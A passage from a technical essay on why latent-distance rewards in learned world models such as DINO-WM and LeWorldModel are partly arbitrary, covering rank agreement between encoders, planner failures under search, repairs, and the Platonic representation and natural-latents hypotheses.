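Kendall's tau looks at every pair of outcomes. If two encoders put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike the CV, it does not change with scale.

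Suppose the first encoder weights a centimetre of block error and a centimetre of arm error equally, and the second stretches the block's direction by a factor of three.

| Outcome | Block error | Arm error | Distance, first encoder | Distance, second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 5 cm | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Q | 1 cm | 3 cm | 3.16 | 4.24 |
| R | 2 cm | 0 cm | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| S | 4 cm | 4 cm | 5.66 | 12.65 |

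From nearest to farthest, the first encoder's order is R, Q, P, S and the second's is Q, P, R, S. Of the six pairs, they disagree on R–Q and R–P and agree on the other four, so

$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33.$$

A robot rewarded using the first encoder would position its arm exactly and leave the block 2 cm off, while one rewarded using the second would leave its arm 3 cm off to get the block within 1 cm.

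Four outcomes are enough to show the arithmetic but too few for a real test, since two random orders of four reach a tau of at least 0.33 in 9 cases out of 24. Tau also gives every pair equal weight, so swapping the first two of four outcomes gives the same tau (0.67) as swapping the last two, even though only the first swap changes the robot's choice. The test should also record how often the encoders agree on the best outcome, much as *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* measures the overlap between the best 10% of candidates in predicted and real rankings. The choice of outcomes matters too, because random ones will mostly be far from the goal, and encoders are most likely to disagree about near misses that trade one object against another.

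High agreement shows that the ranking is stable, but the ranking can still be wrong. Ten encoders that all fail to encode the block will agree perfectly about outcomes that differ only in the arm. Sakib and colleagues found a shared error of this sort in six encodings, including raw pixels, that they tested in environments with walls and corridors. Far from the goal, all six placed views from behind walls as close to it as views along the true path.

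Testing whether a latent distance is correct requires a distance that measures the task itself. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) draws 64 candidate plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs, ranks them by latent cost and by their true result in the simulator, and averages the rank correlation over the pairs. For Push-T, the true cost is the straight-line distance over seven simulator coordinates, including the pusher's velocity and the positions of the pusher and block. As with the task state that Hu and colleagues chose, a designer may not want these coordinates weighted equally.

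## What the designer fixes and what the learning algorithm fixes

The argument that a latent-distance reward is partly arbitrary has four premises:

1. Training leaves some changes of latent coordinates undetected.
2. Some of these changes alter which of two outcomes lies closer to the goal.
3. The reward depends on which outcome is closer.
4. The agent does whatever earns the most reward.

Together, these premises imply that fitting the data doesn't fully determine what the agent is asked to do. Concluding that accidents of training determine the rest also requires assuming that nothing else does. Each premise is true of some systems and false of others.

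### Where the premises fail

In autoencoders with flexible decoders and JEPAs with flexible predictors, the latent geometry can change in many ways without affecting the training loss. If the world meets the assumptions of the Gaussian recovery theorem, only rotations and reflections remain possible. Even without those assumptions, different training runs may produce similar geometries, because the architecture and the optimiser favour some solutions. Separately trained encoders do often resemble each other. The designer hasn't chosen the geometry in that case either, but a stable bias is easier to correct. The designer could measure how the encoder weights the block and the arm once for all retrained copies, rather than after each run, as they would have to if the geometry varied with the seed.

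Undetected changes to the latent geometry don't always change how the reward ranks outcomes. Rotations preserve Euclidean distance, and under suitable conditions the length of a decoded path is the same in every equivalent model. Even when the ranking changes, the best outcome or the optimal policies can stay the same. If the agent can match the goal exactly and only the final state counts, every injective encoder has the same best outcome. If the latent distance is used only to shape a separate task reward, the optimal policies don't change.

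The agent may also fail to find what its reward ranks highest. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested DINO-WM on 64 Push-T tasks with goals taken from demonstrations, so the demonstrator's actions were a known solution to each. The planner failed 20 tasks. In 17 of those, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates saved from the search. Those 17 failures came from a weak search, not from an unintended goal in the geometry.

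However, that comparison doesn't test how the cost ranks near misses, because the known solution ends at the goal, where the latent distance is zero in any coordinates.

### Undetermined, wrong or unreliable under search

A latent distance can be undetermined, as in the matrix factorisation models of Steck and colleagues, where three choices of scale gave identical predictions but very different similarities between items.

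A distance can be fully determined and still be the wrong reward. Pixel distance involves no training, so everyone who uses it gets the same numbers. But Sakib and colleagues found that it gave the arm too much weight on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, as the learned encodings did. They also tested the planning cost of JEPA-WM, a world model built on frozen image features, using the simulator for exact predictions. With this cost, the planner solved none of 72 episodes that involved moving an object, although a linear probe could locate the object from the same features. With the same cost, it solved 65 of the 72 when it aimed at a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead instead of the final goal image. Matching the arm's pose in those frames also moved the object.

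A distance can be right on recorded images but fail on the states that an optimiser finds. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare this with optimising an image until a classifier confidently labels a mosaic of coloured blocks as a cat. They ran DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, a task with two rooms and a door, and executed the plan after every round of the cross-entropy method. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted latent distance to the goal kept falling, while the distance computed from the real final image rose, correctly reflecting the failures.

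More search can make this worse because a candidate can look good for two reasons: it is good, or the model underestimates its cost. If $N$ equally good candidates have independent Gaussian prediction errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the cheapest one looks better than it is by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log N},$$

a formula that Jia and colleagues use. For 300 candidates this is $3.4\sigma$, and for 9,000 it is $4.3\sigma$. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a Push-T plan whose latent cost fell while its actions and predicted states moved away from the training data, which the cost doesn't penalise.

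On Meta-World, Jia and colleagues found that the planning cost separated successes from failures well when computed from real outcomes (AUROC 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but hardly at all when computed from predictions (0.54). This seems to contradict Sakib and colleagues, who blame the distance itself. The two groups' conclusions probably differ because whether a distance is wrong depends on the task. Jia and colleagues used short tasks and a main success criterion that includes the hand's position, so a cost dominated by the hand can still identify successes.

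### Repairing one fault at a time

Replacing an arbitrary latent distance with pixel distance makes the distance determined, but the wrong object can still dominate it. Conversely, Yu and Ye's ranking loss can order the states along a recording correctly and still leave the distances between them undetermined.

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* tested two other repairs, a better distance (the neighbourhood graph) and perfect predictions (from the simulator), both separately and together. The table gives LeWorldModel's success on 100 Push-T problems with goals 50 steps ahead.

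| | Learned predictor | Simulator as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 43% | 58% |
| Graph distance | 61% | 84% |

Each repair helped, and neither replaced the other. On distant TwoRoom goals, perfect predictions alone didn't help the Euclidean planner at all.

Tian and colleagues repair the search without changing the distance. A small network takes each pair of consecutive predicted encodings and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, and the planner adds a penalty if this estimate differs from the sum it planned. The network estimates only the sum because many sequences of five actions connect the same two states, so it can't recover the individual actions. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%. But the penalty only makes plans more realistic and doesn't make the planner give the block more weight than the arm.

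A better distance can also create a new problem when a planner searches with it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* raised success on distant TwoRoom goals from 26% to 98% by replacing only the planning cost. But the most accurate cost wasn't the best one for planning, and the paper concludes that designers must train a learned cost on the kind of states the planner will score.

### A ledger for LeWorldModel on Push-T

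The table groups the main influences on one system's goal by whether the designer, the data or the learning algorithm determines them. The settings come from Maes and colleagues.

| Influence | Setting | Source | Effect on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | One 224 by 224 image | Designer | Leaves out whatever a still image can't show, such as speed |
| Recordings | 20,000 expert episodes | Data | Their spread affects how much each object's error counts |
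| Time step | Every fifth frame | Designer | Affects which changes are easy to predict |
| Loss | Prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg | Designer | Pushes every latent direction toward equal variance |
| Latent dimension | 192 | Designer | Affects how many other features share the distance with the task |
| Norm | Squared Euclidean distance at the last predicted step | Designer | Sets the trade-off between latent errors |
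| Goal image | A later frame of the same recording | Designer and data | Includes the pusher's position as well as the block's |
| Seed | Initial weights and order of the data | Algorithm | Can select among equally good encoders |
| Implicit bias | Nearly straight latent paths | Algorithm | Makes distance grow more steadily along a path |

The designer made several of these choices for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, 192 is the standard width of ViT-Tiny, the image network that serves as the encoder. Maes and colleagues also compared settings by planning success. Setting dropout, which randomly disables parts of the predictor during training, to a rate of 10% raised success from 78% to 96%. Such comparisons let the task's success criterion influence the encoder indirectly, even though training uses no rewards.

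The evaluation picks a random moment in a recording and uses the frame from 25 steps later as the goal image. Nobody composes that image, and it includes wherever the expert's pusher happened to be. Push-T's official success criterion also depends on the pusher's position. In Jia and colleagues' 64 tasks, which had similar goals, the candidate plan that scored best under the planner's objective met the full criterion in 44 tasks but placed the block correctly in 53. Nine of the 20 failures would therefore count as successes for someone who cared only about the block.

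The algorithm's share is harder to measure. Over three training seeds, success averaged 96.0% with a spread of 2.83 points on the same 50 trials, but these figures don't show whether the three encoders rank near misses the same way. The straight paths appeared even though the loss has no term for straightness. Maes and colleagues suggest this happens because SIGReg acts on each time step separately and leaves the structure over time unconstrained.

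Designers can easily overlook the influence of the data. Reusing the Push-T recordings from the earlier DINO-WM project makes results comparable, but it also carries over the experts' habits, including how far they moved the pusher relative to the block. Data can also introduce errors. In the Wall recordings, some position labels disagree with the images, and Tian and colleagues found that the planner's failed plans exploited this mismatch. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels gave 82% success.

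The influences interact, so no party has a fixed percentage share. Suppose the designer doubles the block's latent coordinate, which multiplies its weight in squared distance by four. If new recordings double the block's standard deviation, whitening divides that weight by four and cancels the designer's change. The loss also limits the seed's effect. Under the Gaussian theorem's assumptions, a new seed doesn't change Euclidean distance.

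### Choices with unforeseen effects

Deliberately choosing 192 dimensions is not enough to specify part of the goal, even though another choice might have led to other behaviour. The designer may also have typed in the random seed. If every setting with an effect counted as specification, the seed would count too, and no goal that a computer produces reproducibly could be arbitrary.

Under a more useful definition, a choice specifies something about the task only if the designer could roughly predict which outcomes it would favour. Training an encoder to ignore colour meets this condition, because the designer can expect the robot to treat red and blue blocks alike. Choosing 192 dimensions to match the network's width specifies almost nothing about the task, although it may affect what the robot does.

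A designer can still be to blame for a trade-off they never specified, just as a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it didn't intend.

A design choice can also become part of the specification later, once someone measures its effect. A designer who knows about the noise that Jang and Ryoo attribute to SIGReg and still keeps the plain Euclidean cost has accepted that noise as part of the planning objective. Sakib and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's latent distance orders the block's progress in Push-T correctly only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A designer who knows this can no longer assume that a smaller distance means a better-placed block.

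### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Capable models may all end up with the same geometry, even if training allows others. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more data and more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains what convergence means in that proposal. Independently trained encoders come to share a table of pointwise mutual information, which records how much more often two observations occur together than chance would predict:

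$$K(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

If the inner product of every two encodings equalled this quantity, including the product of each encoding with itself, distances would follow:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 = K(x,x) + K(y,y) - 2K(x,y).$$

The distance would then be fully determined, but it would depend on how often observations occur together, which may not match what a designer cares about.

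The evidence for shared distances is weak. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common similarity scores rise with a network's width even when two representations are unrelated. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers also raises the scores of deeper networks. The authors corrected for both effects by shuffling which samples correspond and measuring the scores that arise by chance. After the correction, models still had similar neighbours for each sample, but most of the convergence in global measures disappeared, and so did the similarity in local distances.

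You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, compared 12 language models with 17 image models on 1,024 captioned images. They found convergence in both local neighbours and the links that join the whole data set together. They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_1 - \log D_2|}{\tau}\right),$$

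where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distances after correction for overall scale. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value at $\tau = 1$, 39% at $\tau = 0.1$ and 6% at $\tau = 0.01$. Part of this decline is built into the formula, since a 10% difference in length gives weights of 0.91, 0.39 and almost zero. The more telling result is that larger models agreed more about neighbours, but this trend flattened as the test demanded closer agreement on distances.

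Comparing images with text is a harder test than retraining one encoder, so these figures may overstate how much a planner's distances would vary. But even small disagreements can reverse the ranking of two near misses. Shared neighbours would better support a distance that counts links in a neighbour graph, because that count doesn't depend on the links' lengths.

Other critics question what the similarity scores mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the comparison data as well as the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations. Even if that inference were sound, a single reality wouldn't imply a single way to weigh block errors against arm errors.

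### World models and bounded distortion

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained DINO-WM's predictor on different frozen image encoders in five environments. They compared the predictors' internal states by counting shared nearest neighbours. Predictors with transformer encoders became more alike during the first ten epochs in most environments, while one with a ResNet, a convolutional network, stayed dissimilar to them. Longer training didn't steadily increase the similarity.

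This convergence doesn't determine the reward, because the planner measures distance between encoder outputs. The encoders are frozen, so training the predictor can't make their distances more alike.

In another test, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with small trained networks converting between them. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP models succeeded in 90% of PointMaze trials and 62% of Wall trials. An MAE model followed by a SigLIP model succeeded in 72% of PointMaze trials and 0% of Wall trials. The successes show that one model can use another's information, but not that distances in their latent spaces match, because the converting networks can undo a stretch of the space.

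The paper's appendix states a condition under which latent distance would be a good guide. There must be positive constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for all relevant observations,

$$a\,d(o,o') \;\le\; \lVert f(o)-f(o')\rVert \;\le\; b\,d(o,o'),$$

where $d$ is the distance that matters for the task. Li and colleagues assume this bounded distortion and don't measure the constants. The constants are crucial, because any encoder that separates a finite set of distinct states satisfies the condition for some $a$ and $b$. The condition guarantees the order of two outcomes only if one is more than $b/a$ times as far from the goal as the other. With $b/a = 3$, outcomes at true distances 2 and 5 could have latent distances 6 and 5, so the planner would choose the worse one. The designer also has to supply $d$, which already contains the trade-off between the block and the arm.

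### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two agents that make the same predictions must share concepts. The agents learn models of the same environment and agree on the probabilities of all observations, but may use different latent variables. *minimal motivation of natural latents* states the requirement that one agent's latent variable must be a function of the other's, whatever model the other uses.

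We can expect an agent that models data well to encode a latent variable mainly when two conditions hold. The variable must explain all the dependence between separate parts of the data, and each part alone must be enough to estimate it. For example, two long batches of tosses of the same coin are independent given the coin's bias, and one can estimate the bias fairly precisely from either batch. An agent that models both batches well should therefore have some variable from which one can calculate the bias.

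With this result, a designer could expect to find a block's position in any model that predicts equally well, if the position met the conditions. But a function can preserve that information and still distort distances. Suppose the goal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the available coins land heads 50% and 99% of the time. One agent stores the probability $p$, and another stores the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

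| Coin | Distance to goal in probability | Distance to goal in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% heads | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| 99% heads | 0.09 | 2.40 |

Each agent can calculate the other's variable exactly, but the first places the 99% coin closer to the goal and the second places the 50% coin closer.

The theory is also unfinished. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in a proof that would have simplified the presentation without losing generality, and describes that problem as open.
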